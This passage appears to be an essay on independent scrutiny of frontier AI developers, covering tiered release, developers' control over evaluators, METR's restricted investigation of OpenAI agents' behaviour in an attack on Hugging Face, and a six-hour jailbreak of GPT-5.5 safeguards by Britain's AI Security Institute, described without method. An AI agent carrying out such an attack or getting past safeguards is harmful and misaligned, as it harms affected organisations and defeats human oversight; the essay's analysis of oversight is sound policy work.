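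Employees who help outside evaluators may need protection too. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an investigation like METR's depends on staff answering questions freely.

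Under tiered release, a developer widens access in stages as the model passes tests. It might begin with embedded evaluators, then admit vetted researchers and paying customers, and publish the weights last or not at all. Özcan and colleagues want openness to increase in proportion to demonstrated safety. They suggest that government AI safety institutes develop the tests and thresholds, because formal international standards take too long. Tiered release helps scrutiny because outsiders' findings can still change the next step, though the length of each stage matters. OpenAI staged GPT-2's release over nine months, whereas Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 11 days after announcing the model.

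A tiered scheme also works badly if only some developers follow it. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In the same period DeepSeek published R1-0528, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1-0528 may have been less dangerous, but no common rule required DeepSeek to test whether it was.

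### Examination by permission

In all these arrangements except uninvited testing, the developer chooses its examiners, decides what they see, and can end their access. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. In its report on the attack, METR acknowledges that its staff knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. A commenter on the report's discussion page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent.

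Earlier arrangements had similar weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which companies could not block publication but could withdraw at any point without the public knowing. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the fix on the final version.

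Publishing the weights avoids most of these problems. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, and a company's critics can download the same files as its business partners. Others can also repeat the tests. Nobody can repeat METR's investigation unless OpenAI gives them access, so readers have to trust the three people who conducted it and the records they received.

Better contracts answer only part of this serious objection. Anthropic's agreement with METR removes the veto and lets METR criticise redactions, but Anthropic could decline to renew it. METR had already criticised redactions on a small scale in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), where it judged five and found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was merely commercially sensitive.

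But publishing weights is also voluntary, and the developer decides which version to publish and what to leave out. xAI, for example, needed nobody's approval to release an old Grok without its training data. Being free to examine a model other than the one in question is of limited use. METR's restricted access to OpenAI's records was more useful than unrestricted access to weights for questions about how a company trains and supervises its systems.

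The law could give examiners access that does not depend on a developer's goodwill. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those officials. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. How independent they are in practice will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, what records the auditor can demand, and whether the public sees the findings.

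Inspection will also depend on which models the rules cover. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their agents did and what engineers had asked them to do. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that this duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI never did that with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
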